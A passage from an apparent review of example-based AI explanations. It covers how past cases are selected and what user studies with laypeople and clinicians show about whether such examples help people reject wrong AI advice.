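All the participants saw only AIDE's sets, because the researchers worried that including other methods would let people guess which answer the researchers hoped for. The study therefore shows that people accept varied sets, but it doesn't show that they would have learned less from four near-duplicates. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to predict what the network would do or to spot a mistake.

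### Varied sets and representative sets

Rewarding difference has a side effect, which Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, point out. An outlier is unlike everything else, so it scores well on diversity. They prefer sets that are representative of the influential examples, and measure this by coverage:

F(S) = Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(i, j)

The formula takes the similarity between each candidate example i and the closest example j in the chosen set S, then adds up these similarities. Suppose the program can show two of ten influential messages, of which six are about a secret admirer, three are about a prize draw and one is unlike the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, let similarity be 1 within a type and 0 between types.

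| Messages shown | Diversity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Two secret-admirer messages | 0 | 6 |
| One secret-admirer message and the odd one | 1 | 7 |
| One secret-admirer message and one about a prize | 1 | 9 |

The last two sets are equally diverse, but the set with the prize message represents more of what influenced the filter.

Schoenegger and Roth tested selection methods on three small language models, without human participants. They scored each set of examples by how well a weighted mix of the examples' gradients could reproduce the gradient of the answer being explained. A near-duplicate adds almost nothing, so a repetitive set gets a low score. Common strategies, such as taking the examples with the highest influence, often scored lower than choosing at random. Their own method, which balances influence and coverage, made better use of a small number of examples.

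They also warn that a system can seem helpful to users even when its examples are uninformative. Users may also fail to understand a set that scores well, since they can't see gradients.

Unusual examples may also be worth showing. To test whether AIDE could reveal what a model had learned, Nematov and colleagues added 110 French messages to the spam data, labelling 88 as spam and 22 as ordinary. When the filter classified new French messages, 99% of AIDE's supporting examples were French spam, and 90% of its opposing examples were ordinary French messages. The figures were only 59% and 25% for a rival method that plays down outliers, because it treated these exceptions as noise although the filter had learned from them.

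### Prototypes and criticisms

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, present odd examples separately from typical ones. Their method, MMD-critic, first selects prototypes, which are typical examples that together represent a dataset, and then criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes represent poorly. Both are selected without reference to a query case, unlike nearest neighbours.

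The method chooses prototypes to minimise a mismatch called the squared maximum mean discrepancy. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides with the same title as the paper, writes it in a form equivalent to

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, pⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(pᵢ, pⱼ)

The dataset has n examples x, of which m are prototypes p, and k is the similarity between two examples. Each sum covers all pairs. The first term is the same whichever prototypes the program picks. The second lowers the mismatch when the prototypes resemble many examples in the dataset, and the third raises it when the prototypes resemble each other.

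For the ten simplified messages, the mismatch reduces to the squared difference between each message type's share of the dataset and its share of the prototypes, added up over all types.

| Three prototypes | Secret admirer, prize and odd, as shares of the prototypes | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Three secret-admirer messages | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.26 |
| Two secret-admirer messages and one about a prize | 67%, 33%, 0% | 0.02 |
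| One of each type | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.13 |

The second set, which contains two near-duplicates, comes closest to the dataset's shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. The most varied set does worse because it makes the odd message look as common as the others. A designer who wants people to know what is usual may therefore have to accept some repetition.

To find criticisms, the program calculates for each remaining example

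f(x) = average similarity to the dataset − average similarity to the prototypes

and favours those for which f is far from zero in either direction. With the second set of prototypes, f is 0.10 for the odd message, −0.07 for a secret-admirer message and −0.03 for a prize message, so the odd message becomes the criticism.

A further term, the logarithm of the determinant of the criticisms' similarity matrix, keeps the criticisms from being alike. For two criticisms with a similarity of s, the determinant is 1 − s². The term is about −0.01 when s is 0.1 but −3.9 when s is 0.99, so it strongly penalizes near-duplicates. In one set of dog photographs, the criticisms included dogs in costumes.

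Kim and colleagues tried the method on four men in a pilot study. Each question showed six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and the participants decided which group a new photograph belonged to.

| What represented each group | Accuracy | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| A random sample | 55% | 1.31 |
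| A large collection, with 100 images per species | 56% | 1.86 |

One man said that the criticisms made it easier to find a group's defining features among the prototypes. But each participant answered only 18 questions that counted. If these were spread evenly over the four formats, each percentage is based on 18 answers, and the advantage of adding criticisms is about two answers. Jitkrittum also raised the number of participants in his questions about the paper. The gap between prototypes and a random sample is larger, but it is still weak evidence because there were only four participants. The task tested how well they understood the groups, not whether they could judge a system's decisions.

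### Selected examples and random ones

A much larger experiment tested selected sets of examples with 631 people. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) showed each person 150 photographs and asked which of two labels an AI system would give to each one. The AI mislabeled 100 of them. Some groups saw no examples, and others saw four, two for each label. Some groups also saw saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered most to the AI.

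Bayesian teaching treats an explanation as a lesson. The program simulates a learner who has seen only the four examples, and calculates the probability that this learner would give the same answer as the AI:

f = P(photo | examples of the AI's label) / [ P(photo | examples of the AI's label) + P(photo | examples of the other label) ]

Suppose the AI calls a photograph of a barn a flagpole. If the photograph has a likelihood of 0.08 given the two flagpole examples and 0.02 given the two barn examples, f is 0.8. The "helpful" sets all had an f above 0.8.

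The program scores the set as a whole, but variety doesn't raise the score. The likelihood depends only on the sum of the internal descriptions of a label's two examples. Two very different flagpoles whose descriptions lie on either side of the photograph's therefore count the same as two identical flagpoles whose description lies halfway between them.

Yang and colleagues spread the sets they call random evenly over the whole range of f instead of drawing an ordinary random sample. About a fifth of these sets therefore had an f below 0.2 and would have led the simulated learner to the wrong label. Part of the advantage of the helpful sets may be that they contained no such misleading examples.

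When the AI was right, helpful sets roughly doubled the odds of a correct prediction compared with random sets, which would raise someone from 80% to about 90%. When the AI was wrong, the difference was small and not significant. Compared with no examples, examples of either kind made no significant difference overall. Examples helped most when the AI was right about categories that people didn't know well, such as similar breeds of dog, but they made predictions worse when it was right about familiar categories.

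Yang and colleagues explain this by belief projection, people's tendency to assume that the AI will classify an image as they would. Someone who recognises a barn expects the AI to label it "barn". Examples can teach people to tell two unfamiliar breeds apart, which is enough to predict the AI's answer when it is right, but to predict a mistake they need to know how the AI differs from them.

People who saw helpful examples with saliency maps predicted 44% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 33% for those who saw no explanation. The improvement probably came from the maps, since examples had no significant effect on predicting mistakes. But people who saw both predicted fewer of the AI's correct answers, 79% compared with 85% for those who saw no explanation.

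In a separate study, 74 people chose which of two pairs of examples had influenced the AI more. They chose the helpful pair 53% of the time over a random pair and 64% over a misleading one. People could often recognise a misleading pair, but they barely distinguished a carefully selected pair from a random one.

### The advice to show varied examples

Microsoft advises designers to include "diverse examples to illustrate multiple dimensions of similarity, avoiding redundancy". For the refused loan applicant, that could mean showing A, who matches on both features, and C, who matches only on debt. Microsoft also warns that people may not find the criteria for similarity meaningful. C would puzzle an applicant who didn't know the bank had matched on debt.

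The advice cites two studies. The QuickDraw experiment did not compare sets of similar examples with sets of varied ones. *Overview-Based Example Selection in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2009) is more relevant. In that study, 20 people taught an image search program concepts such as "product photo". The program showed images it had classified as fitting or not fitting the concept, and people corrected it by labelling some of them.

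In one version, people saw the 42 images on each side that the program was most certain about, which were very close to images they had already labelled. The other versions differed only in the selection, showing 42 images chosen to give an overview of each side. The researchers scored each concept by the average position of hidden target images among about 1,000 results, so a lower score is better.

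| Images shown | Final score | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Most certain | 223 | 176 seconds |
| Overviews | 178 | 197 seconds |

Some of the overviews grouped selected images with their nearest neighbours to help people see what the images had in common. Adding the neighbours made the overviews worse, with a final score of 197 against 159 for overviews without them. People complained that "too many were duplicated".

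This is good evidence for variety when people are teaching a program, because they can correct only the mistakes they can see. People receiving an explanation have a different task. *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026) cites research in which students who saw varied solutions were better at applying what they had learned to new problems, but cautions that pursuing variety for its own sake could lower quality. Learning how a system generally works is similar, so variety may help there too. It may help less when an applicant wants to know why the bank refused one loan.

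Variety also had a drawback for Amershi and colleagues' participants. The overviews included less typical images, which may have made it harder to tell how well the program was doing. With the overviews, people continued for 89 seconds after reaching their best result, compared with 56 seconds when they saw the most certain images, and their later corrections often made the concept worse. They taught the program better with the overviews, but their questionnaire ratings of the two displays did not differ significantly.

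## Mushrooms, diabetes and incomes: when past cases help people reject wrong advice

Ratings can miss a real benefit, as they did with the image search program. They are even less reliable when people must accept or reject a system's advice, because people may like an explanation that leads them into a mistake. Several researchers have therefore let people make the decision and counted how often they were right. Examples seem to have helped people reject wrong advice about mushrooms and incomes, but led them to follow wrong advice about insulin and birds more often. One possible reason is that only some of the examples gave people a way to notice the system's mistakes.

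### Reasons to doubt a mushroom

Mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one can be fatal, so people who identify mushrooms with an app need to know when to overrule it. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, Christina Humer and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation on 501 people. One marked the parts of the photograph that most influenced the classifier, another showed the most similar photographs from its training data, and the third named visual concepts it had detected. Showing similar photographs improved people's decisions the most.

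Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) found in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that marking the influential parts had no significant effect, while the examples helped only when the AI was wrong, which is when a reviewer most needs help. The typical Kannada digits had a similar effect.

The effects varied from one mushroom to another. All three kinds of explanation worked best when they gave people a reason to doubt a particular wrong classification or trust a particular right one. A nearest photograph gives a reason for doubt only if people can see how it differs from the mushroom they are judging.

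Suppose a mushroom picker's app mistakes a deadly death cap for an edible field mushroom. Death caps have white gills, while field mushrooms have pink or brown ones. If the nearest training photographs show field mushrooms from below, the picker can see that the gills are the wrong colour. If the photographs were taken from above, the picker sees several pale caps that look much the same, and feels reassured. The photographs can help even a picker who knew nothing about gills beforehand, but only if the gills are visible.

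So the average benefit depends on which mushrooms the researchers include. If a test had more lookalikes, the nearest photographs could seem useless or even dangerous, although they were chosen the same way.

An earlier mushroom experiment gives weaker evidence about examples. In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues found that people shown both examples and marked photographs made better decisions and trusted the AI more appropriately than people given no explanations, but either kind of explanation could have produced the benefit. Teaching people how the AI worked did not affect their performance, and neither did their knowledge of mushrooms. The team also ran a study at a science and art festival and concluded in *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* that visual explanations can lead to more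 adequate trust and better decisions.

### Insulin advice that had always proved right

People with type 1 diabetes must adjust their insulin to circumstances such as meals, exercise and sleep. For *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) invented a system that advises a higher or lower dose than usual, and asked people without diabetes to imagine relying on it.

The example-based explanations used by Van der Waa and colleagues described two past situations, one on each side of the decision boundary. In their illustration, it is 8 degrees today and the system advises a lower dose. Yesterday it was 7 degrees and the system gave the same advice. Two months ago it was 31 degrees and the system advised a normal dose. The first past case has the same outcome as today's and the second has the opposite outcome, but the system's advice was correct in both.

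Forty-five people took part in the experiment on following advice. Some received these examples, some received rules (such as the temperature at which the advice would change), and some received no explanation. Everyone first made 18 practice decisions and learned after each whether they were right. The system's advice was wrong in six of the 18, so they knew it could be wrong. They then made 30 more decisions.

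People who saw examples followed the advice significantly more often than people who saw no explanation. Rules also made people follow the advice more often, and the difference between rules and examples was not significant. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups, though it was highest with examples.

Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong. However, their measure of following counts right and wrong advice together. We can partly separate the two because each decision had only two options, so rejecting wrong advice always gave the right answer. Let R be the number of extra times someone follows right advice, and W the number of extra times they follow wrong advice. Then

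change in following = R + W

change in correct decisions = R − W

and so W is half the difference between the two changes. Suppose examples lead someone to follow the advice six more times in 30 decisions, with no change in accuracy. They must have followed right advice three more times and wrong advice three more times. If the system was right in 20 of the 30, they follow good advice 15 percentage points more often, but their over-reliance rises by 30 points.

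The examples clearly made people follow advice more often but raised their accuracy only slightly. Accuracy would have risen by as much as following did if the examples had not led people to follow more wrong advice, so they probably did. But with about 15 people in each group, the size of the increase in following wrong advice is very uncertain.

The system's mistakes were also hard to see. In this invented world, a temperature above 26 degrees called for a higher dose, but the system didn't account for heat until it passed 31. It also didn't account for exercise of 18 or 19 minutes, although anything over 17 called for a lower dose. Many errors would have come from values in these narrow ranges. If it is 29 degrees today and the examples describe days at 25 and 33 degrees, the advice could have been right on both of those days and still be wrong today.

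The participants could not check an insulin dose by looking at it, the way a picker can compare the gills of two mushrooms. They had only the rules of thumb they had picked up in practice and examples of the system being right. Several said the examples inspired trust. On average, participants thought the system was right 75% of the time, when the true figure was 67%.

In a separate experiment with another 45 people, rules helped participants identify which factor had decided the advice, but examples did not. Neither format made participants significantly better at predicting the advice in new situations. Their ratings of their own understanding were unrelated to how well they did on either test.

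### Incomes and professions

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) used examples that could reveal the system's mistakes. They asked 26 people either to judge from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, or to guess someone's profession from an online biography. Each participant decided 16 cases alone, then thought aloud while deciding the same cases again with the system's predictions.

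For half of the cases, the explanation was a set of feature weights, which show how much each fact or word contributed to the prediction. For the other half, it was the two nearest neighbours from the training data. Participants saw each neighbour's true answer and the system's prediction for it.

The system was right on 62.5% of the cases. With examples, people were right 71% of the time on both incomes and professions, which was better than they or the system did alone. With feature weights, they were right 61% of the time on incomes and 64% on professions, compared with 61% and 60% without help. Copying the true answers of the nearest neighbours would have given only 63% and 60%, so people must have done more than copy.

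When people overrode the system, they drew on three kinds of intuition. The first was a strong feeling about the answer. One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot, and ignored a prediction that contradicted this. People could read a profile or biography before they turned to the examples, so they kept their first impression. Feature weights interfered with that impression more, especially in the biographies, where the program highlighted words in colour. One participant said they scanned the pink and blue words instead of reading the text.

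People also had intuitions about which features mattered. When shown examples, they used these intuitions to judge whether a neighbour was comparable and what its differences implied. They sometimes learned something new. One participant thought a biography belonged to a psychologist, then noticed an organisation that also appeared in a neighbour's biography, realised it had to do with teaching, and changed the answer to teacher. When shown feature weights, people had to decide whether a precise number was reasonable, and a few rejected correct predictions because they disagreed with a minor weight.

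The last kind of intuition was about the limits of AI. When the system had been wrong about two people very similar to the one in the query case, participants readily concluded that it might be wrong again. Feature weights can also show that a prediction is uncertain, when the evidence for and against it is nearly equal, but participants rarely noticed this.

The table adds up the decisions from both tasks. Each format accompanied 130 correct predictions and 78 wrong ones.

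| System's prediction | Right answers before and after seeing feature weights | Right answers before and after seeing examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (130) | 95, then 114 | 88, then 114 |
| Wrong (78) | 31, then 16 | 38, then 34 |

People made the same number of right decisions with examples as with feature weights when the prediction was correct. When the prediction was wrong, that number fell by about half with feature weights but only slightly with examples.

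The examples therefore limited the harm from wrong advice, but people were still right slightly less often after seeing it than when they had answered alone. With examples, they gave up 14 of their 38 right answers, but corrected their answers in ten of the 40 cases where both they and the system had been wrong. With feature weights, they did so in only three of 47 such cases.

The system's record on the neighbours made a large difference.

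| System's predictions for the two neighbours | Right decisions when its prediction for the query case was wrong | Right decisions when it was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 9 of 33 | 87 of 93 |
| One correct | 5 of 22 | 27 of 37 |
| Both wrong | 20 of 23 | no such cases |

When the system had misjudged both neighbours, people almost always reached the right answer. But 55 of the 78 wrong predictions came without that warning, and people were right on only 14 of those. So two correctly judged neighbours can be falsely reassuring, like the insulin system's past successes. The warning was also unusually reliable in this experiment because it never appeared beside a correct prediction. In another dataset, it might raise many false alarms.

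Chen and colleagues use the same idea to explain why an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin found no advantage for examples over feature weights. Wang and Yin used only past cases that the system had judged correctly, and always showed one with the predicted answer and one with a different answer. The insulin examples were chosen the same way.

The five participants who had done worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples. Chen and colleagues expect examples to be especially useful to people who know little about a task, since anyone can notice that a system has misjudged a similar past case. Still, these five would have scored 62.5% by accepting every prediction.

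Participants' preferences were again a poor guide to which explanations helped them make better decisions. Eleven participants preferred feature weights, ten preferred examples, and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred feature weights had made better decisions with examples.

Chen and colleagues call their numerical analysis exploratory. Most participants had graduate degrees and experience with machine learning, and thinking aloud may have made them examine the explanations more carefully than usual. The comparison between examples and feature weights is fair, but participants never received a prediction without an explanation, so we can't tell how much of the improvement over working alone came from the examples and how much from the predictions.

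### Bird photographs without labels

Casolin, Salim and Newell included the missing condition in a larger experiment. They randomly assigned 274 people to four groups, which received AI advice alone, with feature weights, with examples, or with both. Each participant identified the birds in 12 photographs, saw the AI's advice, and could then change the answer. The AI was right about seven of the 12. Everyone could also consult a reference picture of each species.

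The examples were the two nearest training photographs. Unlike Chen and colleagues, Casolin and colleagues left out the true species and the AI's predictions for these photographs, because the feature weights had no equivalent information. This made the comparison between formats fairer, but people could not see whether the AI had made mistakes on similar birds.

In the table, the first column of figures is the share of cases in which people kept a right answer when the AI gave wrong advice. The second is the share in which they changed a wrong answer to the AI's right one. If someone had no cases of a given kind, the researchers entered 50%.

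| Explanation | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 41% | 67% |
| Feature weights | 84% | 33% | 66% |
| Examples | 79% | 49% | 65% |
| Both | 73% | 50% | 63% |

People who saw examples, with or without feature weights, gave up right answers significantly more often than people who saw no explanation. They also accepted corrections significantly more often than people who saw only feature weights. The examples seem to have made people more willing to follow advice in general, with little effect on their final accuracy.

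Showing people feature weights and examples together worked no better than showing examples alone. Some of Chen and colleagues' participants had suggested combining the two, with the program highlighting the features that matter in each example. In the bird experiment, the combined explanation coloured the pixels of the example photographs, which Casolin and colleagues think may have overwhelmed people with information.

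In a second task, people saw an explanation for each of four new photographs and guessed which species the AI would name. When the AI was wrong, people who saw examples guessed its answer 34 percentage points more often than people who saw feature weights, as long as both examples belonged to the species the AI had named. They could therefore predict the AI's answer, but in the first task this did not help them recognize that it was wrong.

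In 10 of the 12 trials in the first task, both examples belonged to the species that the AI suggested. So when the AI was wrong, people usually saw a bird beside two similar birds of the wrong species. These examples make the mistake easy to understand and easy to accept, much as the handwritten zeros that looked like sixes made a misreading seem less wrong.

This result still conflicts with the mushroom experiment, which also used nearest photographs. The choice of photographs may explain the difference. Only five pieces of advice about birds were wrong, and if those five birds looked much like the ones in their nearest photographs, people would have had little reason to doubt the advice. The reference pictures may also have given every group much of the information that examples could provide.

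### Showing reasons for doubt at the right moment

Designers could make errors easier to notice by adding evidence against the advice, such as a case with the opposite outcome. But people gave lower ratings to blood-alcohol explanations that included a counterexample, and such evidence may also lead people to reject correct advice. Designers might do better to show it only to people who are likely to trust the advice too much.

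Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with written reasons rather than past cases. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

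Trust affected how well people used the next piece of advice. Doctors who initially disagreed with the AI accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they also rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses.

The researchers then added counter-explanations, which gave one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong but did not reject it. One group never saw them, another always did, and a third saw them only after rating their trust above 8. Each group had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

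At moments of high trust, the selective version reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% compared with no counter-explanations, and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Constant counter-explanations helped less. When the AI was overconfident about the science questions, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-explanations than with none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may pay less attention to a warning that always appears.

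Part of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. In another experiment, a ten-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced over-reliance, although it gave people no new information. The method is also hard to use outside a laboratory because people have to report their trust after every decision. The researchers could not reliably detect high or low trust from behaviour alone.

The equivalent for the loan officer would be to see file B, the nearest approval, only when their trust in the system is high. However, nobody in this experiment saw a past case. A written reason points out a possible flaw in the advice, whereas the officer would have to work out why B's approval casts doubt on refusing the applicant.

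### Explanations across many experiments

Results this mixed should average out to a small effect. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles, each of which measured how often people were right in a classification task.

Haag expressed the effects as standardised mean differences, which divide the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread of individual scores. People who had AI advice with an explanation outperformed people who had no help by 0.52, but outperformed people who had AI advice alone by only 0.09. In the bird experiment, individual accuracy in the group without explanations had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 there would be less than two percentage points.

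Even that may be too high, because studies with a greater risk of bias reported larger benefits. Without the studies at highest risk of bias, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

The average effect of example-based explanations was also 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.27. The average was 0.11 for feature weights and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, and the differences between the three types were not significant. This is weak support for any general claim that past cases improve decisions, but the interval includes both a modest benefit and a modest harm.

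An average like this can also hide opposite effects. The bird examples led people to accept more corrections and to give up more right answers, and these effects largely cancelled out. Haag's category combines examples that reveal the system's mistakes with examples that show only its successes. Haag also excluded experiments, such as Chen and colleagues', in which the same people tried several conditions.

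### AI models in place of participants

Larger experiments would help settle these questions, but recruiting people is expensive. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Eoin Kenny and colleagues asked whether AI models could stand in for human participants. They told 14 models to act as participants in reconstructed versions of several earlier studies, including Chen and colleagues' income task.

Each model judged 416 cases in three conditions: without any advice, with a prediction and feature weights, and with a prediction and two nearest neighbours. The researchers then ranked the conditions by the model's accuracy and compared its ranking with the human one, in which neighbours came first, no advice second and feature weights last. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. For three conditions without ties, it is

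ρ = 1 − Σd² / 4

where d is the difference between a condition's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1. If a model swaps two conditions that are next to each other, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.5.

All 14 models had a positive correlation. Four matched the human ranking exactly, one came close at 0.87, and nine scored 0.5. A positive correlation is weak evidence of agreement, because three of the six possible rankings give one. A score of 0.5 could mean that the model did better without advice than with neighbours, which would reverse the most important finding. Or it could mean that the model ranked feature weights and no advice in the opposite order from people, which would hardly matter, since people's accuracy in those two conditions differed by only half a percentage point.

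In the biography task, the models did so well without advice that explanations could help only a little, so the authors based their main results on the income task. They recommend using AI models to supplement human participants, not replace them.

The rankings are based on overall accuracy, so they also don't show whether neighbours helped the models reject wrong predictions. Like the original study, this one had no condition that gave a prediction without an explanation. A designer could use AI models to choose which formats to test on people, but not to decide whether a format is safe.

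### When examples are likely to help

The best-supported condition for rejecting wrong advice is that people must be able to see how the examples differ from the query case. The mushroom experiment and the experiment with typical Kannada digits both suggest this. In the digit experiment, people spotted more errors when the examples looked less like the query image. This condition may also explain why people accepted wrong advice about birds that resembled the neighbouring examples.

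Showing people the system's past mistakes on similar cases looks even more promising, but the only direct evidence is one experiment with 26 people. The insulin, bird, and Wang and Yin experiments are consistent with this idea, since none of them showed people such mistakes and none found that examples helped people reject wrong advice. But those experiments differed from Chen and colleagues' in many other ways.

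Chen and colleagues also suggest that examples work well because people can form their own opinion first. But forming an opinion first cannot be enough, because participants in the bird experiment answered before they saw any advice, and examples still led them to abandon correct answers. A single paper supports showing contrary evidence only when trust is high, and it did not use past cases.

A simple change to the bird experiment would test the role of past mistakes. One group would see the two nearest photographs as before, and another would see the same photographs with the true species and the AI's prediction under each. The photographs should include some birds the AI had misidentified, and the researchers should report separately how often people rejected right advice and how often they rejected wrong advice.

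## Clinicians: similar patients and cases for rival diagnoses

Past cases may be more useful to clinicians than to laypeople, because a doctor comparing two patients' chest X-rays can use medical knowledge to judge whether a similarity matters, while a layperson has to go by appearance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies of how clinicians evaluate explanations of AI predictions about medical images. Most tested heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the AI. Clinicians often rated heatmaps highly, but heatmaps rarely improved their diagnoses. Eleven studies tested example-based explanations, which had the most consistently positive results.

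However, the review's category is much broader than past cases and includes counterfactual images, which a program makes by altering a scan until the AI's prediction changes. The largest of the 11 studies, by Mertes and colleagues (2022), compared such images with two kinds of heatmap. Its 118 participants favoured the counterfactual images on every measure, including trust and satisfaction. Ud Din and colleagues call this the strongest evidence for example-based methods, but the participants weren't medical experts and the images didn't show real patients.

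The results were also less consistent than the summary suggests. In a study with six clinicians, explanations that included prototypes made participants more confident in the AI's predictions, both right and wrong. Ud Din and colleagues mention this result when discussing the weaknesses of heatmaps, but not when discussing example-based methods.

At least two of the 51 studies used real past cases. One, published by Lamy and colleagues in 2019, presented a visual display of similar breast-cancer cases. Ud Din and colleagues list it among the studies that measured clinicians' understanding and decisions, but leave it out of their discussion of example-based methods. The other showed orthopaedists similar X-rays without an AI diagnosis.

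### Three past X-rays and no verdict

In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) asked ten spine specialists and six residents (doctors still in specialist training) to look for fractured vertebrae in 18 X-rays. Each doctor first gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it. A program then showed the doctor three past X-rays with known diagnoses. Two were the most similar X-rays with the same diagnosis the doctor had given, and the third was the most similar X-ray with the opposite diagnosis. The doctor could then change the answer.

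The program never gave a diagnosis, so an opposite-outcome case here is one whose diagnosis differs from the doctor's. Cabitza and colleagues call such explanations "pro-hoc" because the program gives them in place of a verdict rather than after one. They wanted to make doctors stop and think, an approach they call frictional AI.

To find similar X-rays, the program used cosine similarity. For two images described by lists of numbers a and b, this is

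cos(a, b) = Σⱼ aⱼbⱼ / ( √Σⱼ aⱼ² × √Σⱼ bⱼ² )

The result is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions, even if one has larger numbers. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a similarity of 1, although the Euclidean distance between them is 2.24. Cabitza and colleagues chose this measure because it matched human ratings of similarity best in an earlier study.

The doctors were right in 227 of 288 diagnoses (78.8%) before they saw the past cases and 233 (80.9%) afterwards. They changed only 16 diagnoses, 11 for the better and five for the worse. Ud Din and colleagues describe the improvement as significant, but the original paper reports a p-value of 0.53. That value comes from a test that treats the first and final diagnoses as if they were from separate groups. A test that pairs each first diagnosis with its final one gives about 0.21, which is also not significant.

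Based on the published rates of correct diagnosis for X-rays with and without fractures, the doctors' missed fractures fell from 14 to 13 and their false alarms from 47 to 42. Most of the improvement was therefore in false alarms, which are less serious because a further scan can correct them, whereas a patient with a missed fracture may go untreated.

Even this small improvement may not have come from the past cases, because no group looked at the X-rays a second time without them. The experiment also couldn't test whether explanations make doctors less likely to accept wrong AI predictions uncritically, because none of the doctors received AI predictions. Ud Din and colleagues nevertheless count it as one of only two studies that found this effect.

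The program's choice of cases may have discouraged doctors from changing their minds. A doctor who diagnosed a fracture saw two fractures and one healthy spine, whether or not the diagnosis was right. The doctors left 50 of their 61 mistakes uncorrected. When their confidence changed, it rose about twice as often as it fell, so some probably became more confident in a wrong diagnosis. Showing one case for each diagnosis would avoid favouring the doctor's first opinion.

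### Specialists and residents

The specialists improved and the residents did not. The counts below follow from the percentages that Cabitza and colleagues report. (The paper gives one of these as 9%, but it must be 0.9%, because there were only 11 corrections in total.)

| | Specialists | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 137 of 180 (76%) | 90 of 108 (83%) |
| Mistakes they corrected | 10 of 43 | 1 of 18 |
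| Right answers they abandoned | 2 of 137 | 3 of 90 |
| Right at the end | 145 of 180 (81%) | 88 of 108 (81%) |

The residents benefited least from the past cases but rated them as significantly more useful than the specialists did. These ratings would therefore be a poor guide for a hospital deciding which doctors to show the cases to.

Cabitza and colleagues write that the cases helped specialists avoid one mistake in every six diagnoses. The specialists avoided eight mistakes in 180 diagnoses, or about one in 22, by the counts above. The one-in-six figure comes from a formula that converts an effect size into a number of decisions.

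It is also unclear whether the specialists gained more because of their expertise. The residents were more accurate at first and spent about 15% longer on the task, perhaps because they saw it as a test of their skills. The past cases may have helped the specialists more because they had more mistakes to correct. Specialists did correct a larger share of their mistakes, but a gap at least this large in their favour would occur by chance about one time in ten if the cases helped both groups equally.

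### Evidence for both diagnoses

The same research group then tested what it calls a judicial protocol, in which the system presents evidence for two rival diagnoses and leaves the decision to the doctor. In Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), *From Oracular to Judicial*, eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists looked for fractures in 18 difficult X-rays. (Ud Din and colleagues report 10 participants.) After making their own diagnosis, the doctors saw two heatmaps, one supporting a fracture and one supporting no fracture. The experiment used no past cases, so it is relevant only to the value of showing both sides.

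*How to Explain in XAI?* (Fregosi, 2025) describes the explanations as persuasive but not necessarily factual. One of the two heatmaps always supported the wrong diagnosis, so the doctor had to decide which to believe.

Overall, the doctors were no less accurate with the heatmaps than without them, within the margin the researchers allowed. Experienced doctors became significantly more accurate on complex cases (p = 0.045), while less experienced doctors became slightly more confident but not significantly more accurate. Fregosi suggests that two competing explanations may have overloaded the less experienced doctors. The two groups did not differ significantly in how useful they found the heatmaps.

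The result for experienced doctors is encouraging but tentative. The researchers compared groups by experience and examined both accuracy and confidence. Even if there were no real effects, four independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 19% of the time. Like the study with past X-rays, this one had no comparison group that simply looked again.

### How knowledge changes the value of an opposing case

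An opposing case can correct a mistake or talk a doctor out of a right answer. Let a be the share of diagnoses that a doctor gets right at first, h the share of mistakes that the cases lead the doctor to correct, and s the share of right answers that they lead the doctor to abandon. With two possible diagnoses,

change in accuracy = (1 − a)h − as

so accuracy rises only if h/s is greater than a/(1 − a). The specialists in the study with past X-rays were right 76% of the time at first, so they had to correct mistakes at more than about three times the rate at which they abandoned right answers. They did so at about 16 times that rate. The residents needed a ratio above five but achieved less than two.

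A doctor who is right 95% of the time needs a ratio above 19. Experts therefore have less to gain and more to lose from opposing cases, unless their knowledge also makes them much better at telling when one matters.

Suppose a doctor sees a small piece of bone at the front upper corner of a vertebra and diagnoses a fracture. The program then shows a past patient with a similar piece of bone but no fracture. A specialist may recognise a harmless variant that forms while the spine is growing. If they also know that this variant usually has a smooth edge and a fresh break has a rough one, they can check the edge in the new X-ray. A doctor who doesn't know this sees two similar images with different diagnoses and learns only that the diagnosis is difficult.

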